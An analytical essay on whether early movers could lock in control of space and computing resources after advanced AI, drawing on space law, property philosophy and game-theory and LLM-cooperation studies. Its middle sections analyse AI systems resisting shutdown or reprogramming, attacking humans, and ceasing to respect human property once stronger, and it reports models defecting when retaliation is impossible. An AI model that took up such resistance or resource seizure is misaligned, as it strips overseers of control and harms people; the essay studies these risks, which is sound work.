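Most valuable things on Earth already have an owner, while most of the solar system does not. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by taking resources in space before anyone else. The amounts are enormous. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output. (Their figure of "two-billionths" is probably a slip for one part in two billion.)

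Their historical comparison is Russia, which by their count grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbors. Russia still benefits from that land. But other peoples already lived on much of it, so the example shows how long a conqueror can keep what it takes by force, rather than the effects of claiming something nobody holds.

Tom Davidson described the mechanism in more detail in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Suppose AI lets the United States produce 90 percent of the world's output. Eventually the United States reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and other countries catch up. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it still has them after the others catch up.

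In this example, the leader claims only as much as its share of output. Davidson left open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the resources. Other countries might foresee this and try to stop it, although the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. Physical details also matter, because solar collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out. A latecomer with more heat-resistant equipment could therefore take light from an early mover without touching its collectors.

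Claims to other stars might last even longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light. They also think a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely.

### What space law allows

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country doesn't gain ownership of a site on the Moon by landing there first. The text published by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, says all states are free to use outer space on a basis of equality, and no state can appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". But neither provision limits how much one state may use, so an early mover might occupy most of the best places without formally owning any of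 them.

In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes it as an attempt to get around the Outer Space Treaty by recognizing private firms' property claims without claiming any territory in space for the country. The law covers the material a company has obtained, not the asteroid it came from, so mining companies, like drillers who share an oil field, have a reason to extract it before others do.

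The Artemis Accords, American-led principles for activity on the Moon, add some protection for places. About 60 countries have signed them, but China has not. According to AllMind's *The Artemis Moon base project is legally dubious*, a short news summary, the Accords explicitly allow resource extraction and "safety zones", and critics argue this conflicts with the treaty. If others have to keep their distance from a working site, whoever starts work there first gets something close to possession.

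Clearer law might restrain a leader even without a world government to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if a grab for space resources plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

### When the leader would win anyway

The first-possession convention is responsible for an early mover's advantage only if the early mover would have had less without it. If agents settled disputes by strength instead, a holder stronger than its challenger would still keep the resource, but a weaker holder would lose what the convention would have let it keep. The convention therefore makes the most difference when the holder is weak.

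A leader may also pull ahead by growing faster, without winning any disputes at all. In Davidson's model, AI and robots let a country turn its output into more labor, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. If A starts at 60, B starts at 40 and k is 0.001, they initially grow by 6 and 4 percent a year, and the gap then widens:

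| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **10** | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| **15** | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| **16.5** | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives A infinite output two months later, so the formula can't hold for long. But B never yields anything to A in this example, and B's output nearly triples.

Davidson considered the objection that countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow all the others together. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much, and he thinks AI might take the United States past half on its own. Another objection is that breaking off trade would hurt, since no country makes everything it needs. But a country that expected to double its output every year or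 faster might accept a temporary loss.

Davidson took the copying of technology more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would earn the most by directing production in places such as Germany. The new robots, and much of the knowledge of how to build them, would then be in Germany. He concluded that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

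One commenter in the LessWrong thread *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* found this objection less convincing, arguing that once AI systems do all the sensitive work, no human will know the secrets well enough to leak them. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

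Because of that condition, the convention matters more than it appears to in the growth model. At the start, the small nation would be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, and others could seize or destroy its data centers. It could outgrow the rest of the world only if others respected its holdings while they could still take them.

A single company would be even more exposed. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion worth of machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its rivals will catch up in nine months, it must double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world first, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He initially thought this unlikely, because he expected doubling to take about a year at first, but he later came to think it more plausible. Either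 way, the company's government would have nine months to take it over.

The same test applies to space. A leader that claimed 90 percent of the solar system would probably be strong enough to keep it after the others matched its technology. One that claimed 40 percent would depend on the others respecting its claims or failing to unite against it.

### Humans as weaker holders

Humans may become the most important case of a weak holder. Suppose a challenger would win a fight with probability p, gaining V if it won and losing C if it lost. If the holder is sure to fight, the challenger yields when pV is less than (1 − p)C. In the running example, with a prize of 4 and a loss of 10, it yields unless it would win more than 71 percent of fights. If it would win 99 percent, only a loss more than 99 times the prize would stop it. Human owners facing much more capable AI systems would therefore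 need some protection besides their own ability to fight.

Salib and Goldstein think that current law makes a fight more likely. An AI company will want to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system will have reason to resist. They give the two sides these payoffs, with the AI system's listed first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
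| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this game, an agent facing an attacker gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, whereas in the Hawk-Dove game it would do better to yield. Each side therefore attacks whatever it expects the other to do, and no rule about who arrived first could prevent that unless something changed the payoffs.

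Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off might not change the payoffs enough. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans put the AI system to work for human goals, and the right makes its position less bad. The system obeys only if it gets more than 1,000 by obeying. Humans must also keep more than 3,000. Otherwise they would rather leave the system alone, and it would then attack. The two sides have 5,000 to divide, so both conditions can hold. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, they would have only that much to divide, and no version of the right would work.

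Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side could rely on a court to enforce the deal. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. A court could not enforce a single broad promise of peace, because a side that broke it successfully might also destroy the courts.

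This calculation assumes that distant trades are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but no number is enough if the two sides are too impatient. An endless series of trades is worth more than 5,000 only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94 percent of the current one. With one trade a day, that means valuing a payoff a year from now at more than about 80 percent of the same payoff today. Frequent trade therefore helps a great deal. Fear can still ruin the arrangement, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

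These rights would also change who counts as an early mover. A retired AI system could keep its money and computing time instead of losing everything to its successor, so it would already own property when newer systems arrived. Humans would probably own a shrinking share of the world's resources, but they would be paid for what they sold to AI systems.

### Whether stronger agents would respect old claims

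AI systems might agree to trade while they were weak and stop respecting human property once they were strong. Salib and Goldstein give a simple example of why two sides might avoid war. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect to end up with 40 percent. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent.

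The same arithmetic shows how much humans could keep if they started with everything and AI systems became stronger. The AI systems would accept peace only if their share was at least as large as what they expected to win by fighting, which leaves humans with at most the following:

| AI systems' chance of winning | If war destroys 20% of resources | If war destroys 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60% | 50.5% |
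| **90%** | 28% | 11% |
| **99%** | 21% | 2% |

Even if humans were as strong as the AI systems, then, they could not count on keeping everything just because they had it first. If future trade with humans were worth as much to the AI systems as 30 percent of all resources, the most humans could keep would rise from 28 percent to 58 percent (first column, middle row).

Humans might have something to trade even if AI systems were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing them herself would mean giving up $500 in billings. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

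But the argument fails if energy is the scarce resource. People need energy to live, so an AI system that did the work more efficiently than they do would gain by taking their energy instead of hiring them. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also that a nearly all-powerful system would have no reason to trade with humans or to fear a war.

Property rights might help a moderately strong AI system reach that point, because it could use its earnings to become more capable. Humans who saw this coming might want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and they would have to report to regulators. A system that broke these rules could lose money or access to markets. But these penalties work only while humans are strong enough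 to impose them.

The evidence that trade protects weaker parties is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious conflict today. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But American Indians traded with European settlers for generations and still lost most of their land. That case is closer to what worries people about AI, because the balance of power kept shifting in the settlers' favor.

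Strong AI systems might have a selfish reason to respect old claims, because newer systems will eventually overtake them. Davidson discusses a similar worry among people. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. He doubts that the worry would stop a group united by an ideology, or a country whose government could prevent a split.

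Copies of a single AI model could be united in this way and might take human property without fearing one another. Systems from many developers, each likely to be overtaken within a year, would have more reason to fear the precedent that taking it would set. Human claims would probably be safer among many such systems, especially if the systems' own property depended on the same courts and rules.

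## Rules that would share contested resources more evenly

A claim may be unfair to agents that arrived too late to make one, even if everyone respects it. Which rule would be fairer depends on what the agents are owed, which might be equal chances of getting a contested resource, equal time with it over the long run, or time in proportion to what each has contributed.

Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that when people have equal claims to something only some of them can have, a lottery gives each an equal chance in place of an equal share. Saunders prefers lotteries to auctions because lotteries keep out unjust influences, and thinks an artificial lottery can be better than a "natural" one that may be biased. Giving a resource to whichever agent arrives first is a natural lottery of this kind. If random network delays decide which agent reaches a machine first, the chances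 are equal, but if one developer has faster chips, its agents will win nearly every time.

Some claims may be stronger than others. In the philosopher John Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* defends this theory against one objection. When only one claimant can have something, the theory implies a weighted lottery. If A paid for three quarters of a machine and B paid for the rest, A would have a 75 percent chance of getting each hour of its use. The weights are much harder to set if A found the site and B wrote the software.

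A fair lottery can have a lopsided result. If A and B toss a coin for one hour of use and again for a second, one of them gets both hours half the time, whereas taking turns always gives them one each. Broome thought the fairness of giving everyone a chance could sometimes outweigh the fairness of the outcome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, disagrees and argues that chances should matter only when the outcomes are equally fair. On that view, agents that meet repeatedly should take turns and toss a coin only for one-off disputes.

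### Whether arriving first earns a claim

A defender of first possession could reply that the claims are not equal, because whoever arrived first has the better one. The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, gave a reason for favouring possessors that has little to do with merit. He imagined people in a new society deciding who should own what. Ideally, each thing would go to whoever could use it best, but people would never agree on who that was, and a rule that caused such arguments could not keep the peace. They would therefore settle on "the most natural expedient" of letting everyone keep what they have. Habit makes this easy to accept, since people grow attached to things they have long used and don't miss things they never had.

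Hume argued that this rule shouldn't last once a society exists, because if people could always keep what they had, nobody would ever have to return anything and every injustice would be rewarded. For things without an owner, he favored first possession, which attracts the most attention and settles ownership without delay. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, he conceded that such rules depend a good deal on chance and often leave things with people they don't suit. Trade can correct the mismatch, but the early mover keeps the money from the sale, as in the earlier example.

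The economist Robert Sugden developed Hume's idea using game theory. *Possession* (Sugden, 2005) starts from the division of oil and gas under the North Sea. The claimants were states that could harm one another and needed a division most of them would accept. *The Evolution of Property Rights* (Krier, 2008) summarizes Sugden's reasons for expecting people to settle on possession. Possession stands out because it already connects a person to a thing. It is usually clear to both sides and hard to fake, whereas rivals could keep arguing about who needed the thing more. It also suggests that the holder did some work to get the thing.

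Which rule stands out depends on experience, though. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes Sugden's account of a bridge on his way to work that was too narrow for two cars. Sugden reasoned by analogy with "first come, first served" and correctly guessed that the driver who was closer to the bridge when the two saw each other would go first. Agents that have mostly worked with file locks may make the same guess, while agents used to schedulers that rotate jobs might expect to take turns.

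Possession can also be unclear. Hume retells the story of two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced, and the slower one threw his spear into the gate before the other reached it. Hume thought it impossible to decide which colony owned the city. Software agents could have the same dispute if one reserved a machine while another was already loading a job onto it.

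In his *Second Treatise*, the English philosopher Locke based ownership on work instead. He argued that people own their labor, so they come to own the apples they pick and the fields they plow. He even thought that a hunter had a claim to a hare while still chasing it. Krier recounts that an American court later required hunters to capture an animal before they could own it, because the court expected a rule based on pursuit to cause endless quarrels.

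Locke attached conditions to claiming property that favor latecomers. A claimant must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone drinking from a river does. Nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils, and if the crops on a fenced field rot, someone else may take the field. The spoilage condition resembles the use-it-or-lose-it rules for airport slots and satellites, which holders have found easy to meet. The requirement to leave enough is much stricter, because if 24 agents want 12 machines, the first 12 can't each keep one permanently and leave as much for the others.

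Locke's answer to scarcity was that work makes resources go further. A farmer who gets as much from ten cultivated acres as from a hundred wild ones has, in effect, given 90 acres to everyone else. This is a fair defense of an early mover that stops at ten acres, but not of one that also claims the other 90.

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) weakened Locke's condition. In his version, a permanent claim is legitimate if others aren't made worse off by losing their freedom to use the thing, and a claimant who would make them worse off can compensate them. He doesn't count latecomers' lost chance to claim the thing themselves, which is a large part of what they lose. Under this rule, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if other holes existed when they acquired it. But Nozick thought such cases would arise only in catastrophes, because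 a society with private property produces so much more than people would have without it.

In the running example, a contested resource is worth 4 and losing a fight subtracts 10 from an agent's payoff. Without a convention, each agent expects 1.2 per meeting. With that baseline, a permanent holder could satisfy Nozick's condition by giving the latecomer 1.2 each time and keeping the other 2.8. It could give less if secure claims benefited the latecomer in other ways. His condition therefore guarantees latecomers a minimum but not an equal share.

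Applying Nozick's remarks on patents would help latecomers more. A patent stops people from using an invention that they might later have made themselves, so Nozick suggested that the patent should last about as long as they would have taken to invent it. By the same reasoning, an agent that reaches a machine two periods before its rival should have it to itself for two periods and then share it.

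Theories that trace ownership back to a first claim also face the problem that few possessions have a history free of injustice. Lovett (2023) argues in *Property and non-ideal theory* that everything people possess has been stolen at some point, so a theory that requires an unbroken chain of just transfers implies that nobody owns anything. Under his revised theory, the rich owe compensation for this history, and redistribution makes them pay it.

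Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, argues that people who will never agree on a fair distribution can still cooperate if they treat existing property as valid unless there is a good reason not to. Lindsay denies that this approach is inherently conservative, since a society can build more complex institutions, including liberal ones, on settled property.

Lindsay's argument for first possession is strongest for machines that agents already hold and have planned around. It is much weaker for next year's machines, because a lottery announced in advance would not disrupt anyone's existing holdings.

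### Five rules for one machine

Suppose A and B both want a machine that is worth 4 per round to whichever of them uses it, and A always arrives first. The loser of a fight loses 10, and the winner gets the machine for that round only. The agents could follow any of these rules:

- Under first possession, A keeps the machine.
- With a coin toss, a public toss picks the user in every round.
- With alternation, they take turns, starting with A.
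- In an auction, they bid for each round and divide the winning bid equally between them.
- With expiry, A's claim ends after five rounds, and a coin toss then assigns each new five-round claim.

If the auction price is p, the winner gets the machine and half of its payment back, for a net gain of 4 − p/2, while the loser gets p/2. Winning is better than losing as long as p is below 4, so bidding stops at 4 and each agent gets 2.

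| Rule | Expected totals after 100 rounds (A, B) | What both must see or trust | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First possession** | 400, 0 | Who holds the machine | Rush to claim it, or hold it without using it |
| **Coin toss** | 200, 200 | The toss and the list of claimants | Rig the toss or enter under several names |
| **Alternation** | 200, 200 | The record of turns and the list of claimants | Alter the record or take turns under several names |
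| **Auction** | 200, 200 | The bids, the payments and the list of who shares them | Bid up the price in order to lose |
| **Expiry** | 210, 190 | The clock, the toss and the list of claimants | Enter each toss under several names |

Tossing a coin or taking turns prevents fights for the same reason that a first-possession rule does. Under each rule, the agent that the rule doesn't favor expects to lose 3 by fighting and nothing by yielding.

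The fairer rules may also be more stable. If agents that fought were banned from the machine, a ban would deprive B of an average of 2 per round under a coin toss or alternation, but of nothing under first possession. The fairer rules would therefore weaken Grafen's desperado effect, in which those with no prospects have no reason to avoid fighting.

Expiry is riskier if the winner of a fight can take over the rest of a claim. A new five-round claim would be worth 20, enough to fight over, and only claims of one or two rounds would be safe. Without the coin toss, A would reclaim the machine each time and end up with all 400.

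The auction works best when one agent can make better use of the machine. Suppose a round is worth 6 to A and 4 to B. With a coin toss or alternation, they get a combined average of 5 per round. In an auction, A wins every round and the combined value is 6. If the price is 4 and they split the payment equally, A ends up with 4 and B with 2. B might bid the price up to almost 6 and get nearly 3, though it would regret this if A dropped out early. But if B has no money, A wins at a price close to zero, and the result is almost the same as under first possession.

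Sharing weakens the incentive to improve the machine. Suppose the current user can spend 6 on an improvement that adds 1 to the machine's value in this round and in each of the next nine. The improvement is worth making because it adds 10 in total. Under first possession, A would get all 10, so it would make the improvement. The user would expect only 5.5 with a coin toss or an auction and would get 5 with alternation, so it would not make the improvement under any of these rules. With five-round claims, an agent would make the improvement at the start of its claim, when it expects 7.5, but not in the last round, when it expects 5.5.

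If the agents split the investment in improving a shared machine, each would contribute 3 and get back about 5, so they could still improve it. But they would have to agree first, whereas a permanent holder can improve a machine alone.

Handovers also waste time. Suppose each one lowers the agents' combined payoff by 1, as in the earlier example of saving one job and loading another. If the agents alternate every round, the average value of the machine falls from 4 to 3. If a coin toss decides each round, it falls to 3.5, because the same agent wins again half the time. With turns of five rounds, it falls to 3.8.

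### What possession does without

First possession requires less infrastructure than the fairer rules. A newcomer only has to see that another agent is using the machine, even if the two have never met and share no records. The rule is therefore most useful where there is no common authority or register, and least useful on a cluster whose scheduler already records every job.

A coin toss requires a source of randomness that both agents trust, which they can create themselves. Each picks a secret number and publishes a scrambled version of it, which commits the agent to the number without showing it. Both then reveal their numbers. Agent A wins if the sum is odd, and agent B wins if it is even. As long as one agent chose at random, the other can't control the result. However, the agent that reveals last can see that it will lose and refuse to reveal its number, so the agents must also agree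 that refusing counts as losing.

Taking turns needs no randomness, but both agents must know whose turn it is. Agents that start each task with no memory of earlier ones would have to look this up in a record that neither can alter.

Coin tosses, turns and shared revenue also depend on an agreed list of claimants, and software can easily create more claimants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If A registers nine identities and B registers one, A gets 90 percent of the lottery tickets or turns, so A's payoff per round becomes 3.6 and B's becomes 0.4. The auction gives the same result if every identity gets an equal share of the revenue.

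A small fee for each identity might not solve the problem. Suppose two agents can each buy as many identities as they like, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total. An agent that spends x against a rival that spends y expects 4x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium both spend 1, and each expects a payoff of 1. That is less than the 1.2 each would expect with no convention, but more than the zero that equal agents would expect if they raced to be the holder. Giving turns to developers instead of agents would help, because it is harder to set up a fake company than a fake agent.

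A limit on how much each agent can claim makes extra identities useful. Under simple first possession, they don't help a holder, because the holder keeps the machine whatever name it uses.

### Whether learning agents take turns

Nobody would have to impose turn-taking if agents learned it by themselves. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would, using groups of two to ten simulated agents. In each contest, every agent either moved toward a single prize or held back. An agent that arrived alone got a reward of 100. If several but not all arrived together, each got a small share, and if all of them did, nobody got anything. The agents were simple learners that kept a table of how well each move had worked in each situation.

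In perfect alternation among n agents, each wins exactly once in every run of n contests. The researchers' main score measures how close a group comes to this. For each run of n contests, it divides the number of different agents that reached the prize by the total number of arrivals, squares the result and applies a penalty for ties. Suppose that, among three agents, B wins, then C wins, and then A and B tie. Three different agents made four arrivals, so the squared ratio is (3/4)² = 0.5625. The agents held back five times instead of the ideal six, so the tie penalty is 5/6 and the score is 0.5625 × 5/6, or about 0.47.

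The square root of the average score shows what fraction of the group would have to take perfect turns, with the rest never winning, to do equally well. The table gives this fraction for learners that could remember who won the previous contest, for agents that moved at random, and for a group in which one agent always wins:

| Agents | Learners | Random moves | One agent always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
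| **2** | 57% | 70% | 50% |
| **3** | 38% | 60% | 33% |
| **5** | 25% | 49% | 20% |
| **8** | 22% | 38% | 13% |
| **10** | 22% | 33% | 10% |

The learners were worse at taking turns than agents that moved at random, and groups of up to five learners did only slightly better than a monopoly. Ten learners did about as well as a group in which two agents alternated and the other eight never won.

Most of this does not show up in common measures of fairness. One of them, the lowest total reward divided by the highest, was 0.96 out of 1 for the groups of five learners. Agents that keep arriving together get the same small rewards, so their totals are similar even though they rarely get the prize to themselves. The measure also excludes any agent that earned nothing.

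Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the problem showed up in an ordinary fairness score when there were only two learners. The score was 0.49 when one learner came to monopolize the prize, compared with 0.97 for random moves. Neither learner had a head start, so a lasting holder emerged without any early mover. With five agents, the results resembled an artificial sequence in which three or four agents stopped winning alone for at least 90 percent of the run.

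The researchers suggest several reasons for the failure. An agent that lets another win gets its reward only when its own turn comes, too late for a simple learner to connect the two. The other agents are changing their behavior at the same time, and the agents can't communicate. With more than three agents, an agent that remembers only the last winner also can't work out whose turn is next.

These results may be too pessimistic about other agents. A learner that held back got nothing, and insisting never left it worse off than that, so yielding had no immediate advantage. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, an agent facing a determined opponent does better to yield. The learners were also far simpler than agents built on language models. In an earlier two-player game that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, some pairs of people came close to perfect alternation when they could see each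 other move.

The second paper also introduces a faster measure, which the researchers timed with up to 2,000 agents. It compares each agent's number of wins with an equal share. It also compares the agent's average wait between wins with the n − 1 contests it would wait under perfect alternation among n agents. The measure can also handle unequal claims, where an agent entitled to a share w of the wins should wait an average of 1/w − 1 contests. An agent with a quarter share, for example, should wait three.

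But an average can hide a long wait. Suppose A uses a machine for four rounds and B uses it for the next four. Each agent has three waits of zero and one of four, so the average is 1, the same as if they had alternated. The paper's formulas give this sequence a perfect score, but the slower measure gives it only 0.36. Tracking each agent's longest wait would also show the difference, which matters when A, the early mover, can use its four rounds to get ahead before B has had any.

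## How agents and developers could adopt a fairer convention

Under any of the fairer rules, agent A, which always arrives first, would lose about half of what it gets under first possession to agent B. A holds the machine and therefore has a strong reason to refuse the change, even if both agents agree that taking turns would be fairer.

This problem arises because A and B already know who is early. They could avoid it by agreeing on a convention before they know, or their developers could build a norm of fairness into them. Agents could also bind themselves to certain terms in advance. Once a convention exists, latecomers would have to break it, buy it out or find an authority to replace it.

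### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be early

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of being the one that always arrives first. Over 100 rounds, each then has an even chance of getting 400 or nothing under first possession, and is certain to get 200 by taking turns. An agent that cares only about its average total is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 200. If it values a total at its square root, for example, the gamble is worth ½ × √400 = 10 to it, the same as a certain 100, so it would take any guaranteed total above 100 instead.

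Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this argument to the United States and China. Suppose that one of them will gain a decisive lead and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1, and that each regards every tenfold increase as equally valuable. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much as a certain 100 units, whereas an equal division would guarantee each side 5,000. The surplus, which is what remains after each side gets the least it would accept, is 9,800. It shrinks as the odds become lopsided:

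| Leader's chance of winning without a deal | Least the leader would accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 100 | 9,800 |
| **90%** | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| **95%** | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| **99%** | 9,120 | 879 |

The leader would accept an equal division until its chance of winning passed about 92 percent. Waiting for more information reduces the expected surplus. If the odds are even now but will soon be 90 to 10, the surplus will fall to 6,016 whichever side pulls ahead. A side that is already ahead may still hold out for better terms, so the other may have to offer it extra to settle early.

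The argument assumes that both sides dislike risk. Two AI agents trained to maximize their average winnings would gain nothing from an equal division, unless it also spared them a race that used up resources. The argument also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. Developers racing to build the same technology may well be this optimistic.

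The eventual winner must also keep its promise when it could take everything. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so neither could win by a single violation. They could also jointly build an enforcer, or give AI systems the power to carry out the deal even against the side that built them. Nobody has tested such systems. A shorter deal would be easier to sign, and there is a partial precedent in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But the stronger side would get better terms at each renewal, so both might race to be stronger before the next one.

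People might also sign away a great deal before they understand its value. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for very little, and much of the wealth went to a small group of insiders. Forethought therefore considers limiting how much of their future resources people could commit, perhaps to 10 percent, and letting a later AI model void deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. A limit would also reduce the benefits of deals, since a deal between great powers with a 10 percent limit would still leave 90 percent of the resources to the winner.

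Governments would have to negotiate such a deal while none of them was clearly ahead. Developers could start with a smaller agreement, such as one on how their agents will share a cluster that nobody has built yet. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that today's developers are better placed to agree than the more capable AI systems that will follow, because the developers know less about which arrangement would favor them.

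### Building fairness norms into agents

Developers could train agents to share no matter who arrived first, but developers who work separately may choose different norms of fairness. Suppose one schedule for a machine is worth 6 to agent A and 2 to agent B, and another is worth 3 to each. An agent that maximizes the total will insist on the first schedule, while an agent that protects whoever is worse off will insist on the second. Both norms are impartial, since neither depends on which agent is which, but the agents may both end up with nothing if they can't agree.

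Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when such agents meet. Two of their four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its color.

The other two games had several ways to cooperate, and the agents preferred different ones. In one game, the agents scored only if both picked the same option, and each option suited one of them better. The other was an adapted Coin Game in which the agents could collect some coins only by moving onto them together. Always collecting coins together produced the highest total but benefited one agent more. Under a norm that also valued equality, the other agent could sometimes take a coin for itself.

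Some of the agents played a form of tit-for-tat, doing whatever was best under their own norm and punishing an opponent for departing from it. When there was one obvious way to cooperate, even separately trained agents typically did. In the other two games, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they had the same norm and much worse if they had different ones. In the adapted Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook an opponent's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

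As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of norms it could accept. If an opponent followed a different norm, the agent chose again from its own set, and it punished only real cheating. In the game of matching options, agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts two norms will end up following whichever one a more rigid opponent insists on. Developers choosing norms therefore face something like the Hawk-Dove game. A rigid agent does best against flexible ones, but two rigid agents with different norms both do badly. The experiment was also easier than real life, because the agents knew each other's rewards. Companies would often have reason to hide or misstate theirs.

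Later tests suggest that separately developed language models do differ in this way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size was. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models. A norm that a developer builds into one model may therefore not carry over to the next release.

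Some norms also depend on the threat of retaliation. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round but never in the last, when its opponent could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. Latecomers need early movers' agents to behave more like Claude Opus 4.6, because an early mover that is far enough ahead need not fear retaliation.

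An agent may also behave differently when it represents someone. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose how to split a sum of money with another player. If that player rejected the offer, both got nothing. Average offers ranged from 7.5 to 67.9 percent of the sum. A large Llama model offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself, but suggested offering about 20 percent when it advised a human. Developers would have to test a fairness norm in the role the agent will have.

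Giving every agent the same simple norm would prevent some of these clashes. But in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds they did worse than they could have together. They had split the resource equally instead of finding out what each needed.

Using the same model everywhere wouldn't solve the problem either. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the same family were better at matching each other's choices without communicating, and that more reasoning didn't help. But in Hawk-Dove, one agent must insist while the other yields. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model generally coordinated well, but copies of open-weight models did worse than the game's equilibrium when they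 had to choose different actions. The copies would still need a coin toss or another cue to tell them apart.

Torges suggests that standards bodies could help developers agree on compatible features. Developers would mostly keep to such an agreement without outside enforcement, because a developer whose agents can't reach deals loses too. Regulators could also require developers to test new systems against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt to whoever came first, but this might make developers race to deploy first and set the norm. Developers would therefore need to agree on a set of acceptable norms before bargaining agents are widely used. One large developer could defeat the plan by deploying an agent that rigidly follows a norm favoring that developer.

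### Racing to make a binding demand

An agent can also gain a first-mover advantage by being the first to make a binding demand. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents might rush to commit before others do. In a game of chicken, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

This advantage can work against a holder. In the running example, suppose B, which holds nothing, binds itself to fight for A's machine whatever happens, and A learns of this. A now does better to yield, so B gets the machine by committing first, even though A arrived first. But if A has already bound itself to fight, neither can back down and both expect −3.

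People find it hard to bind themselves like this, but an AI system might do it by changing its code. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, this small difference locks them into a war.

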